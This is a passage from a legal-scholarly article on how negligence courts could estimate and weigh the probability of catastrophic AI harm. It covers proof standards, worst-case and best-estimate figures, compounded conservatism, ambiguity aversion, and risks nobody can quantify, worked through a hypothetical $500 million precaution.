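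*Cardoza-Fonseca* shows that the size of risk a person must prove depends on the legal rule being applied. Congress had written one rule that required harm to be probable and another that did not. In negligence, the break-even probability sets that size. The case is a limited precedent because the Court was interpreting particular words in a statute, and because a 10% risk is 2,000 times the break-even probability in the worked case. Its example also assumes that everyone knows how many men the government takes, so the opinion gives no guidance when one expert estimates one man in ten and another estimates one in a million.

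That gap affects the facts-first reading generally. The five experts could agree about every test result and incident but disagree about how much danger those findings reveal. The court would then have proven facts but still need a way to get from them to P. The approach that best fits both the cases and the formula is probably to require ordinary proof of the underlying facts and then average the credible estimates of the risk they created.

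### Comparing rival accounts

Cheng (2013) argues that courts should apply the preponderance standard by comparing the probability of the plaintiff's account with that of a rival account, rather than using the fixed 50% threshold that lawyers have in mind. The plaintiff wins if the ratio is greater than 1. This avoids the conjunction paradox. If a plaintiff shows that two independent facts are each 60% likely, the chance that both are true is only 36%, so the plaintiff seems to lose despite having proved each part of the case. Under a ratio test, the plaintiff could still win if 36% is more than the probability of any account the defendant offers.

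Pandya (2025), in *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence*, similarly uses likelihood ratios to compare the claim that a roommate who kept a gun at home shot the plaintiff with the claim that someone else did. In an AI case, a court could ask whether the test results would be more probable if the precaution reduced the risk by 1 in 1,000 or by 1 in 1 million.

In the worked case, suppose the plaintiff adopts the fourth expert's account and the court compares it with each of the others. If all five are equally credible, every comparison is a tie, and the developer wins because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. Suppose instead that the fourth expert is slightly more convincing and has a 24% chance of being right, against 19% for each of the rest. The plaintiff's account is then more likely to be right than any other, so the developer is in breach. But there is a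 57% chance that the precaution wasn't worth its cost, so there is no breach on the threshold reading.

That result depends on how the court groups the rival estimates. The first three experts all think the precaution cost more than it would save. If the court counts them as one account with a 57% chance of being right, the developer wins. Accusations against different suspects are separate accounts, but 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million are points on the same scale. Cheng's approach is therefore more useful for disputed events than for choosing a value of P.

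### When the evidence is thin

Some scholars think that a probability above 50% is not always enough, because the evidence behind it may be too limited. In the standard example, a blue bus runs someone over, the defendant operates 80% of the blue buses in town, and there is no other evidence about whose bus it was. When Leggatt put this to an audience at a legal conference, about two-thirds of those who answered thought the plaintiff had proved the case. Leggatt disagreed, because the evidence was not specific enough and left out too much, such as which company's buses used that street. Wright (2009) argues in *Proving Facts* that a bare statistical probability, however high, cannot justify a belief about what happened on a particular occasion.

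This objection is weaker when the dispute is about the size of a risk. The blue-bus evidence seems inadequate because it describes buses in general, and the court has to decide which bus caused one accident. In the worked case, nobody claims a catastrophe has happened. General evidence about how often similar safeguards fail is directly relevant to how dangerous it was to release a model without one.

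A broader objection is that a probability can rest on a lot of evidence or very little. Stein (1998), in *An Essay on Uncertainty and Fact-Finding in Civil Litigation*, calls the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight. For example, if you have no idea whether a coin is rigged, you will give even odds on heads, and learning that it is fair will leave those odds unchanged but much better supported. The 40% in the worked case has very little weight. It comes from treating five people as equally credible because the court has no reason to prefer any of them.

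Leggatt makes a similar point with a jar of 100 black and white marbles. A sample of 20 contains 13 black ones, and a larger sample of 70 contains 40. Leggatt says that the larger sample makes a black majority in the jar less probable but gives the conclusion a firmer basis. The first claim is wrong, at least if every mixture of colors was equally likely at the start. The proportion of black marbles in the sample falls from 65% to 57%, but the probability that most of the jar is black rises from about 92% to about 98%. So the probability already reflects some of what Leggatt calls the adequacy of evidence. Stein's coin is the better example because the evidence improves while the probability stays the same.

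A court with too little evidence does not have to choose among unconvincing theories. The *Popi M* sank in the Mediterranean in near-perfect weather, and the owners claimed on their insurance, saying that a submarine had hit the ship. The trial judge found this very hard to believe but accepted it because the insurers' explanation seemed almost impossible. In 1985 the House of Lords reversed the decision, saying that the judge could have found that the owners hadn't proved their case. A judge in the worked case could likewise decide that the evidence does not support any value of P, and the developer would win.

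If courts applied this rule strictly to AI catastrophes, plaintiffs would almost always lose, because there are no past catastrophes to study. Stein points out that when the evidence is thin, someone has to bear the risk of a mistake, and that who should bear it is a moral question. The answer could reasonably depend on why the evidence is thin. If testing the model could produce better evidence, the court should order the test before deciding. If the developer could have run that test before release and chose not to, the missing results are a weak reason to rule in its favor.

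## Best estimates and reasonable worst cases

When evidence about a danger is thin, people often use a high figure for the risk to be cautious. A *reasonable worst case* is such a figure, taken from near the bad end of the credible range. A *best estimate* is usually the mean or median of the range, and is not deliberately high or low. In the worked case, a court could call either the median (1 in 100,000) or the mean (1 in 450) its best estimate, and treat the fifth expert's 1 in 100 as its reasonable worst case. The developer is in breach on the mean and on the worst case, but not on the median.

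### What each figure is for

To decide whether a precaution is worth $500 million, we need to know how much harm it would prevent on average. A deliberately high estimate would make some precautions look worthwhile when they cost more than they save. Planners, however, need a reasonable worst case, because a flood wall built to the height of a typical flood would be too low for about half of all floods.

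*The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, published by the National Academies, is a defense of cautious estimates by one member of an expert committee. It gives the example of a traveler with a plane to catch. Being a minute late is worse for her than waiting a minute at the gate, so she allows more time than the trip will probably take. If a late minute is 19 times as bad as an early one, her best plan is to allow enough time for 95% of trips. But she is choosing how much time to allow, while a court applying the Hand formula has to decide whether one precaution with a fixed cost was worth taking, so the court needs the average rather than a high percentile.

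The British government uses reasonable worst cases to plan for emergencies. Its *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* defines them as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes." For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, the reasonable worst case is that half the population falls ill. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, published with the 2023 edition, says these scenarios do not predict what is most likely to happen.

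Officials settle how bad the scenario is before they estimate its likelihood. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), likelihood is the chance of that scenario happening at least once in five years, or in two years for deliberate attacks. The 2026 guide puts the pandemic's chance at 5% to 25%. Officials therefore build caution into the size of the harm, and a plaintiff could not cite the register as a precedent for inflating P. Its likelihood scale would not help much with the worked case either, because every probability below 0.2% gets the same score. The government classes AI as a long-term "chronic" risk and assesses it by a separate method.

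Even for planning, one bad scenario may not be enough. In 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on a single reasonable worst case for each risk. It also recommended that they assess a wider range of scenarios and consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to cope with one. A negligence court similarly needs a range, because a precaution might stop a moderate accident but do nothing about the worst one.

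### The American rule on worst cases

American law once required federal agencies to describe the worst case. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 makes agencies publish an environmental impact statement before taking major actions that could significantly affect the environment. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, wrote a rule for statements with missing information. If the information was essential and the cost of getting it wasn't exorbitant, the agency had to get it. Otherwise the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm and, if it went ahead, analyze the worst case and give "an indication of the probability or improbability of its occurrence."

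Yost (1983), who led the drafting of the regulations, wrote that the rule applied in "rare but important circumstances." Courts enforced it strictly. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler*, the Fifth Circuit required a worst-case analysis for a deepwater port at Galveston, Texas, where a tanker might spill its whole cargo of oil.

The Ninth Circuit went further in two cases about herbicide spraying in Oregon. Masterman (1989) criticizes these decisions in *Worst Case Analysis*. In 1983 the Bureau of Land Management argued that it did not have to analyze a worst case unless it was probable. The court disagreed, because the rule treated the worst case and its probability as separate questions. A year later the court found the Bureau's new analysis inadequate. Nobody had established a safe dose of the herbicides, so the Bureau had to assume for the analysis that they caused cancer, and then discuss how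 likely that was.

The Council came to believe that the rule could lead to "endless hypothesis and speculation," as it wrote in the Federal Register (1986). It had considered limiting the analysis to effects above a probability threshold, but dropped the idea after critics objected that this would weaken the analysis of unlikely disasters. The rule it adopted in 1986 had no worst-case requirement. An agency that could not get the information had to say what was missing and why it mattered, summarize the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the effects by generally accepted methods. It still had to discuss unlikely catastrophes if the analysis had credible scientific support, was not pure conjecture, and stayed within reason.

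This text is better read as a threshold of evidence than as a threshold of probability, which is how Weiss reads it in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*. A one-in-a-million accident would qualify if scientists understood how it could happen, but a risk that someone had guessed to be 10% would not. A court could sensibly separate AI scenarios the same way, by asking whether tests or incidents support each step before asking how likely the whole scenario is.

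The Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst-case analyses after 1986 because it thought the duty came from older cases interpreting the Act. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* notes the irony that, while the justices were preparing their opinion, the *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil, overwhelming efforts to contain it.

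The 1986 rule is no longer in force either, since the Council withdrew its regulations in 2025. That year the Supreme Court also told judges, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, to defer substantially to agencies about what an impact statement should cover. Neither version of the rule set the standard of care for private companies. In an AI case, they are useful mainly as two tested ways of handling a disaster nobody can rule out. The agencies' experience with the 1978 version suggests that a worst case is of little use without evidence of how it could happen.

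### Acting before anyone proves harm

Courts have given regulators more freedom to be cautious when a statute requires them to protect health. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), a federal appeals court required a company to stop dumping mine waste in Lake Superior, although nobody had proved that the fibers in the waste were making people ill. But the court gave the company time to change its methods instead of closing the plant immediately. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), another appeals court upheld limits on lead in gasoline. The National Academies quote that court's observation that "reasonable medical concerns and theory long precede certainty."

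In the 1980 *Benzene* case, the Supreme Court struck down a strict limit on workers' exposure to benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. The plurality said that the agency that set the limit first had to show that existing exposure more likely than not posed a significant risk. But when interpreting the scientific evidence, the agency could use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, and so risk protecting workers too much rather than too little.

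One argument for this kind of caution is that it is fairer to burden an industry with unnecessary regulation than to let victims suffer from too little. Adelman quotes this view in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle*. Adelman notes that overregulation can sometimes do more harm, but accepts that underregulation is sometimes clearly worse.

That argument is harder to use in a negligence case. The regulators were acting under statutes such as the Clean Air Act, which has long called for "an ample margin of safety," while negligence law requires only reasonable care. And the Hand formula already compares the two mistakes, by weighing the money wasted on a needless precaution (B) against the expected harm from omitting a needed one (P × L).

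### How caution compounds

The best-known objection to cautious estimates is that their errors multiply when they are combined. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser described how the Environmental Protection Agency, when estimating cancer risks in the 1980s, tended at each step to choose the assumption that gave the higher answer. Its models assumed people were outdoors all day, even though most people spend most of their time indoors. It used results from the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal and counted benign tumors along with malignant ones. Each choice may look prudent, but if a risk is the product of five independent factors and an analyst doubles each one, the result is 32 times too high.

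The same thing happens with percentiles. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, showed that if each independent input is at a given upper percentile, their product is at a higher one. Suppose five factors are equally uncertain and each is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The 95th percentile of each is 1.645 standard deviations above its middle value on the logarithmic scale. Adding five of these gives 5 × 1.645, but the standard deviation of the sum is only √5 times as large as that of one factor. The product is therefore

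5 × 1.645 ÷ √5 = 3.68 standard deviations

above its middle value. That is close to the 99.99th percentile, with only about a 1 in 8,500 chance that the true figure is higher.

An estimate of marginal risk reduction has at least three factors. Suppose an expert's middle values are a 5% total risk, a 1% share for the defendant's system and a 2% reduction from the precaution. The expert thinks each has a 5% chance of being at least five times higher. If the three errors are independent and lognormal, the possible figures for the worked case are:

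| Figure the expert reports | Marginal risk reduction | Expected loss avoided | Breach, if B is $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | No |
| Mean | About 1 in 24,000 | About $420 million | No |
| 95th percentile of the product | About 1 in 6,200 | About $1.6 billion | Yes |
| Product of the three 95th percentiles | 1 in 800 | $12.5 billion | Yes |

An expert who described the last figure as a 95% upper bound would be wrong by a factor of almost eight. Cross-examination could expose the error if the expert had to give a range for each factor. The size of the error depends on how independent the factors are. If all three tend to be high together, the product of their 95th percentiles is much closer to the true 95th percentile.

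Cautious figures can also lead people to choose the more dangerous option. In another of Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples, chemical A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing cancer. Chemical B is probably harmless but has a 5% chance of carrying a 1 in 1,000 risk. Someone who compares worst cases will choose A, even though the overall risk from B is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, half the risk from A.

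When the EPA proposed to cut lead in gasoline in the 1980s, critics warned that refiners would add more benzene. The agency had estimated the danger of benzene by extrapolating from workers who breathed more than 1,000 times as much as the public. For lead, it had counted only effects documented near existing levels of exposure. Comparing the two estimates directly therefore favored keeping the lead. Even so, the benzene estimate was fewer than four cancers a year from service stations, while removing the lead might have prevented 5,000 deaths a year.

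Releasing an AI model that finds software flaws can raise the risk, but so can withholding it. If a plaintiff challenging the release may use the worst-case outcome of releasing the model, the developer can fairly use the worst-case outcome of withholding it. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong rule of precaution is paralyzing because it forbids every option, including doing nothing.

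### What best estimates leave out

The National Academies' defense of caution includes a good mathematical reply to the compounding objection. When an estimate is very uncertain, a few very high possibilities pull the mean far above the median. If one standard deviation is a factor of 10 in either direction, the mean is 14 times the median and the 90th percentile is 19 times the median. If it is a factor of 25, the mean is about as high as the 95th percentile. With more uncertainty than that, multiplying several 95th percentiles would give a figure below the mean.

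So the strength of the compounding objection depends on how wide the uncertainty is. In the table above, one standard deviation was a factor of less than 3 for each input, and multiplying the upper bounds gave about 30 times the mean. The five experts in the worked case are much further apart, and their mean is higher than four of their five figures. A plaintiff who can persuade the court to use the mean gets much of the benefit of a cautious figure without having to defend an exaggerated one.

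The other reply is that a best estimate covers only what somebody has thought of. Unknown ways for a chemical to reach people, or unknown interactions between chemicals, could make the true risk higher. An expert who adds up the known pathways to AI catastrophe will likewise leave out any that nobody has imagined, and Weil accepts this by calling such a sum a minimum. Surprises can also be good, and the National Academies' author admits that people might be more resistant to a pollutant than expected. Still, any list of the ways a system could fail is probably incomplete.

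An unknown pathway adds to the total probability of catastrophe, but the Hand formula needs the marginal reduction in risk from the precaution being assessed. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons would not prevent an unforeseen power grid failure, so it would be a mistake to add an allowance for surprises to the filter's benefit. The allowance makes more sense for general precautions, such as a reliable way to shut a model down, which might stop failures that nobody predicted. Even then, an expert should state the allowance separately and explain its size, because nobody can check it if it is hidden in a cautious value for another factor.

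### Relying on either figure in court

A reasonable developer should be able to rely on a best estimate, if that means the average of the estimates the evidence supports. Relying on the *most likely* figure is harder to defend, because it ignores any small chance that the risk is much higher. If a developer's staff had warned of such a chance, the developer could not reasonably plan as if the warning were certainly wrong.

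Showing that other companies did the same wouldn't be a complete defense. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court found the owner at fault after comparing the cost of a radio with the cargo lost without one. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, can already influence what courts consider reasonable.

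The European Union's AI Act gives a court limited help in estimating P, because its criteria for classifying models don't measure the probability of catastrophe. As Kierans and colleagues describe it, the Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk." It presumes that a model has the capabilities necessary for this classification if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Regulators can also consider benchmark results, the model's autonomy and how many businesses use it. A court might infer from a model's classification that its developer should have taken severe risks seriously, but not whether a precaution reduced those risks by 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million.

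A plaintiff should be able to present the worst case as evidence, along with its probability, as the 1978 rule required. If the fifth expert's figure has a 2% chance of being right, the court should give it 2% of the weight. A plaintiff can rely more on the worst case when the precaution the developer failed to take was an emergency plan, because a developer may be careless to plan only for mild accidents. But the court would still have to decide whether a better plan was worth its cost, which depends on how likely the developer was to need it.

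Using a cautious figure for both probability and loss counts caution twice. If the two are independent, equally uncertain and lognormal, setting both at their 95th percentiles puts their product at about its 99th percentile. Some people think a disaster that kills 1,000 people at once is worse than 1,000 separate deaths. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt this, but say that anyone who believes it should put a higher value on the loss rather than inflate the probability. A dislike of unknown odds raises the separate question of whether society should pay extra to avoid them.

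P and L can also describe different events. The experts in the 2026 survey thought AI far more likely to cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage than to kill a tenth of humanity. Multiplying the probability of the smaller disaster by the loss from the larger one would give the expected loss from an event nobody had forecast. Suppose a $500 million precaution reduces the chance of a $1 trillion loss by 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a separate $100 trillion loss by 1 in 1 million. Each reduction is worth $100 million, so the precaution saves an expected $200 million, less than it costs. A court that multiplied the larger probability by the larger loss would value the precaution at $10 billion, fifty times too much, and find the developer in breach for not taking it.

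## Ambiguity aversion and risks that resist measurement

If a court averages the experts' estimates and gets 1 in 450, it treats the disputed risk as no worse than a known risk of 1 in 450. Many people would rather face the known risk. Economists call uncertainty about a probability *ambiguity*, and this preference *ambiguity aversion*. If careful people are ambiguity-averse, a court might expect a developer to spend more than the average benefit on a precaution against a danger whose probability nobody knows.

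### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One urn has exactly 50 of each color, and nobody knows the mix in the other. A player wins $100 for drawing the winning color. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the 50–50 urn both when red was the winning color and when black was.

No single probability can explain both choices. Someone who avoids the unknown urn when red wins seems to think the chance of drawing red from it is below 50%. Avoiding it when black wins suggests they think the chance of drawing black is below 50% too. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%.

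Ellsberg's better-known example uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose A over B, as if red were more likely than black, but D over C, as if black were more likely than red. C and D are the same as A and B, with an extra $100 for drawing yellow. The statistician Leonard Savage had argued that a rational person ignores any outcome that pays the same under both options. When Ellsberg offered Savage these choices, Savage also broke this rule, and he stood by his choices.

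Ambiguity can also arise when every adviser gives a precise probability. In one part of an experiment by Baillon and colleagues (2012), two advisers gave different precise figures, so the person relying on them had no single probability to use. A court that hears the five experts in the worked case is in the same position.

### Formulas for unknown odds

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a very cautious rule in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. The decision maker lists every credible probability, works out each option's expected utility under each one, and keeps the lowest result:

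value of an option = its lowest expected utility under any credible probability

The best option is the one with the highest value. In the worked case, this seems to mean using the fifth expert's estimate of 1 in 100, so omitting the precaution costs an expected $100 billion.

That shortcut works if the experts agree about the risk that would remain with the precaution in place. If they don't, maxmin can be surprisingly lax. Suppose one credible theory puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% with or without the precaution, while under another the precaution would cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.5%. Both options do worst under the first theory, with an expected loss of $1 trillion without the precaution and $1 trillion plus $500 million with it. Someone following maxmin would therefore skip the precaution, even though it would prevent $100 billion in expected losses if the second theory is right.

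A less extreme rule, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, mixes the best and worst cases. Applied to P in the Hand formula, it is

P = α × highest credible probability + (1 − α) × lowest credible probability

where α is the weight on the worst case. Setting α at 1 gives the maxmin shortcut, and setting it at 0 gives complete optimism.

The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, also uses the estimates in between and how credible each one is:

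value of an option = q₁φ(U₁) + q₂φ(U₂) + …

Here U₁ is the option's expected utility if the first expert is right, and q₁ is the chance of that. The function φ gives bad expected results more weight than averaging would. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as averaging.

The choice of curve can change a verdict, and negligence law does not specify which one a court should use. With three equally credible experts at 1 in 15,000 and two at zero, the developer was not in breach under averaging, because the expected saving of $400 million was less than the precaution's cost. If the court's dislike of an expected loss grows with the square of that loss, omitting the precaution is as bad as a certain loss of $516 million, and the developer is in breach. If the dislike grows with the power 1.5 instead, the equivalent certain loss is $474 million and there is no breach.

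### Half a percent of pessimism

The Hurwicz mix gives a striking result in the worked case, where the credible range runs from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100. The precaution is worth its cost if

α × (1 in 100) + (1 − α) × (1 in 10 million) is more than 1 in 20,000

which is true whenever α is above about 0.5%. Even someone who puts 99.5% of the weight on the best case should buy the precaution, or very nearly.

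This could look like a robust finding, since people with very different attitudes to ambiguity would agree on it. But it depends almost completely on the top of the range:

| Highest credible probability | Weight on the worst case needed for breach |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 20,000 | No weight is enough |

The bottom of the range hardly matters. Replacing 1 in 10 million with zero leaves the required weight at 0.5%.

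The average also implied breach only if the fifth expert was at least 0.5% likely to be right, and a good cross-examination could make the expert less likely to be right in the court's view. In the Hurwicz mix, however, α describes the court's attitude to ambiguity, and it applies to the highest estimate, however weak the reasons for it. Suppose 999 experts say 1 in 10 million and one says 1 in 100. If they are equally credible, their average is about 1 in 99,000 and there is no breach. With a 10% weight on the worst case, P is about 1 in 1,000 and the developer is in breach by a wide margin.

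Ellsberg proposed a rule that mixes the worst case with a best estimate, weighted by the decision maker's confidence in that estimate. The rule has much the same weakness. If the best estimate is the median of 1 in 100,000, any confidence below about 99.6% results in a breach.

So whoever sets the range largely determines the 0.5% figure. A court using such a rule would have to be strict about which estimates count as credible, perhaps by requiring scientific support at each step, as the 1986 environmental rule did for unlikely disasters.

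### What the models of accident law find

Economists have used these rules to study how liability law works when people don't know the odds of an accident. They usually compare negligence with strict liability, under which the injurer pays for the harm even if they were careful.

Teitelbaum (2007), in *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, considers accidents that only the injurer can prevent. The injurer partly trusts an ordinary probability and partly looks at the best and worst cases:

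value = (1 − δ) × expected value + δ × [α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case]

In Teitelbaum's accident model, δ measures how ambiguous the risk is. As ambiguity increases, pessimistic injurers take more care and optimistic ones take less. Neither strict liability nor negligence is generally efficient under ambiguity, but Teitelbaum concludes that negligence is more robust to it.

*Ambiguity and Accident Law* (Chakravarty and Kelsey, 2016) adds a victim who can also take care. In its simplest example, an injurer pays x² for x units of care, and each unit reduces the damage from an accident by one unit. If the chance of an accident is 1%, the efficient level of care is 0.005. Under strict liability, a fully pessimistic injurer with δ at 0.2 chooses 0.104, about 20 times the efficient level, because even a little ambiguity can affect the choice more than such a small probability does.

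Under negligence, the same injurer takes exactly the care the court's standard requires, because meeting it removes all liability. Most optimists also meet the standard, since falling just short would make them liable for the whole loss. In the same example with a 25% chance of an accident, even a completely optimistic injurer falls short only if δ is above about 0.94.

These results explain how a developer would respond to a clear standard, but not how a court should set one. Chakravarty and Kelsey assume that the court faces no ambiguity, partly because it may have data on similar accidents, though they accept that there is a case for relaxing this assumption. A court dealing with AI catastrophe has no such data and hears the same conflicting experts as everyone else. In their model, care also reduces the size of the damage rather than its probability. They ask how someone who doesn't know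 the probability of a loss could know how care changes it. They expect most of their results to hold either way, but any expert who offers a figure for marginal risk reduction would find that question hard to answer.

In *Does Ambiguity Matter for Ex Ante Regulation and Ex Post Liability?*, Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo (2017) apply the smooth model to firms with hazardous activities. They find that managers who dislike uncertainty spend too much on precautions, and contrast this with earlier work in which uncertainty made firms spend too little.

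In a 2017 article, Franzoni finds that strict liability works better than negligence when the injurer is less averse to risk and ambiguity than the victim and can estimate the probability of harm with less ambiguity. An AI developer may fit this description, since it can test its own model and its potential victims can't. But in an earlier draft, Franzoni found negligence preferable when harms are correlated and there are many victims. That makes sense if each victim bears a small share of a loss that would ruin a single company. The harms from a catastrophe would be highly correlated, but the victims' individual losses would not all be small.

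The models conflict partly because they measure efficiency differently. Chakravarty and Kelsey's main measure includes the damage and the cost of care. Franzoni's also includes the parties' dislike of uncertainty, so efficiency depends on who faces the unknown odds. Under negligence, the victim faces them, because the victim bears the loss from any accident that happens despite reasonable care.

Franzoni (2024), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, finds that negligence is best if the injurer thinks harm more probable than the victim does, and that strict liability with damages above the victim's loss is best if the injurer thinks it less probable. In both cases, the loss falls on the party who thinks it less likely. Developers are usually more optimistic than the people suing them, which would favor something like Weil's punitive damages, but some senior staff at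 AI companies give much higher estimates of the probability of extinction than the public does.

### How judges and jurors respond

Viscusi (1999) studied almost 100 judges and found familiar biases in their beliefs about risk. These biases mostly didn't affect their attitudes toward legal decisions, but the exceptions included ambiguity aversion, hindsight bias, and mistakes about the negligence rule itself. The judges also made systematic errors about small probabilities of large losses, the kind of risk in the worked case. Viscusi recommended judicial review and help from expert risk analysts.

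Jurors seem to do worse. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi gave accident cases to almost 500 jury-eligible people. They often misapplied the negligence rule, especially when a large loss was improbable, and they penalized companies for having weighed the cost of a precaution against the risk. Such penalties would discourage AI developers from measuring risk carefully, even though careful measurement is one of the few ways to reduce ambiguity.

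Ambiguity affects how large a risk seems as well as how people feel about it. Viscusi and colleagues surveyed 646 people in Greensboro, North Carolina, and found that the precise risk people considered equivalent to an ambiguous one depended greatly on the amount and type of ambiguity. For example, if one study puts a risk at 100 in a million and another puts it at 300 in a million, someone might treat it as equivalent to a known risk of more than 200 in a million, the average of the two estimates.

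An ambiguity-averse judge or juror may therefore already be adding a premium without saying so. If the law required them to add one openly, the developer might pay it twice.

### Whether to add a premium

Cass Sunstein makes the best-known legal argument for special caution in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He rejects a general rule of precaution but defends a narrower one, which calls for extra protection against worst cases when the outcome could be catastrophic, while taking account of what the protection costs. One reason is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Another is that politicians delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Sunstein also relies on the distinction between risk, where probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where nobody can assign them.

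Only the point about uncertainty supports a premium in a negligence case. The Hand formula already counts the full expected loss, and a court judging a past decision is not putting anything off.

Another argument is that not knowing the odds is itself a burden on people exposed to a risk. Chakravarty and Kelsey call this burden a "subjective externality." They think the law clearly should control physical damage, but expect controlling the subjective kind to be more controversial. A premium based on the subjective externality would charge the developer for the public's unease even if no catastrophe happened.

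Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein doubt that ambiguity aversion is rational. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), they suggest that people in Ellsberg's experiments are applying a habit that serves them well elsewhere. Declining a bet on an urn with unknown contents is sensible in ordinary life, where the person offering the bet may know what is in the urn, but it makes no sense if nobody has rigged the urn.

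They also argue that ambiguity-averse people either fail to follow their own plans or turn down free information. Suppose someone prefers bet D (black or yellow) to bet C (red or yellow) in the 90-ball urn, but learns before choosing that the ball is not yellow. They must now choose between black and red, and their dislike of unknown odds leads them to choose red. But switching to red leaves them with bet C, which they had rejected. To avoid this, they might pay *not* to learn whether the ball is yellow. It would be strange for a court to adopt a rule that could make it refuse a free test result.

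People may also not dislike ambiguity in the situations that matter here. Ellsberg found that a minority preferred the urn with unknown proportions, and he considered this preference just as reasonable as the majority's. Chakravarty and Kelsey cite evidence that it is most common when people face losses and very unlikely events, and a catastrophic accident is both a loss and very unlikely.

A premium could also draw money away from familiar dangers. *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks* (2019) points out that precise estimates of low probabilities require large samples, which are hard to get for new risks. New and rare dangers will therefore nearly always be more ambiguous than common ones. If a new danger and an old one each kill 100 people a year on average, a premium would make society pay more to save people from the new one.

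The costs of a precaution may also be ambiguous. Suppose delaying a model's release would lower the probability of catastrophe by between zero and 1 in 1,000. With a 10% weight on the top of that range, the delay is worth $1 billion, twice its direct cost of $500 million. But suppose the delay would also hold up medical research worth between zero and $20 billion. Putting the same 10% weight on the top of that range adds $2 billion to the cost, and the delay is no longer worthwhile. A court that added a premium only to P would be assuming that only AI's harms are uncertain.

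On balance, the case against a premium is stronger. The average already gives high estimates appropriate weight, and the size of any premium would be hard to justify to the side that had to pay it. A jury applying the ordinary reasonable-care standard may still think a sensible person would pay a little extra when the average benefit is close to the cost, and the standard does not clearly forbid that conclusion.

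Ambiguity is often a better reason to investigate than to pay extra for precautions. If the three experts say 1 in 15,000 and the other two say zero, the developer's cheapest choice is to skip the $500 million precaution and accept an expected loss of $400 million. If a test could show which group is right, the developer would have a 60% chance of needing to spend the $500 million and a 40% chance of spending nothing, an average of $300 million. The test is therefore worth up to $100 million, and a developer who refused to run it for $20 million could be careless even though skipping the precaution was reasonable given what it knew.

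### When nobody can give a number

A judge might conclude that no estimate of the risk is good enough to use and leave the risk out of the calculation, which amounts to treating it as zero. The Ninth Circuit did not let the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration do this in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008). The agency had compared costs and benefits to set fuel economy standards for light trucks, but it gave no dollar value to the carbon dioxide emissions that stricter standards would prevent because it considered the estimates too uncertain.

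The court held that this was arbitrary. It said that although the record contained a range of values, the value was "certainly not zero." The agency had also put dollar values on other uncertain benefits, such as energy security. Despite the wide range, a federal working group in 2010 adopted a central value of about $21 per ton of carbon dioxide, with alternatives from about $5 to $65.

A plaintiff could cite the case against a developer who says that an unmeasurable risk should count for nothing, but it would help only a little. A fuel economy standard can be made slightly stricter or looser, so any value above zero might change it. Breach is a yes-or-no question, and a probability above zero may not be enough to establish it. At the first expert's estimate of 1 in 10 million, the $500 million precaution is worth only $1 million. The agency also had a duty to explain its decision, and the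 court could send the rule back for more work. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has the burden of proof, and a jury can't send the question back.

Some AI risks may be harder to value than carbon emissions because nobody has thought of them yet. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual idea of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but not their probabilities, is too optimistic for frontier AI. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who counts only the disasters that have happened would put the expected loss from an AI catastrophe at zero, much as the agency did with carbon.

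They propose having one team write detailed scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate each scenario's probability and cost. The US government already does part of this for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive cesium across Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the wind speed and the amount of explosive. That exercise produces only a figure for L, the cost of a given attack, whereas underwriters in the new proposal would also have to estimate the probability.

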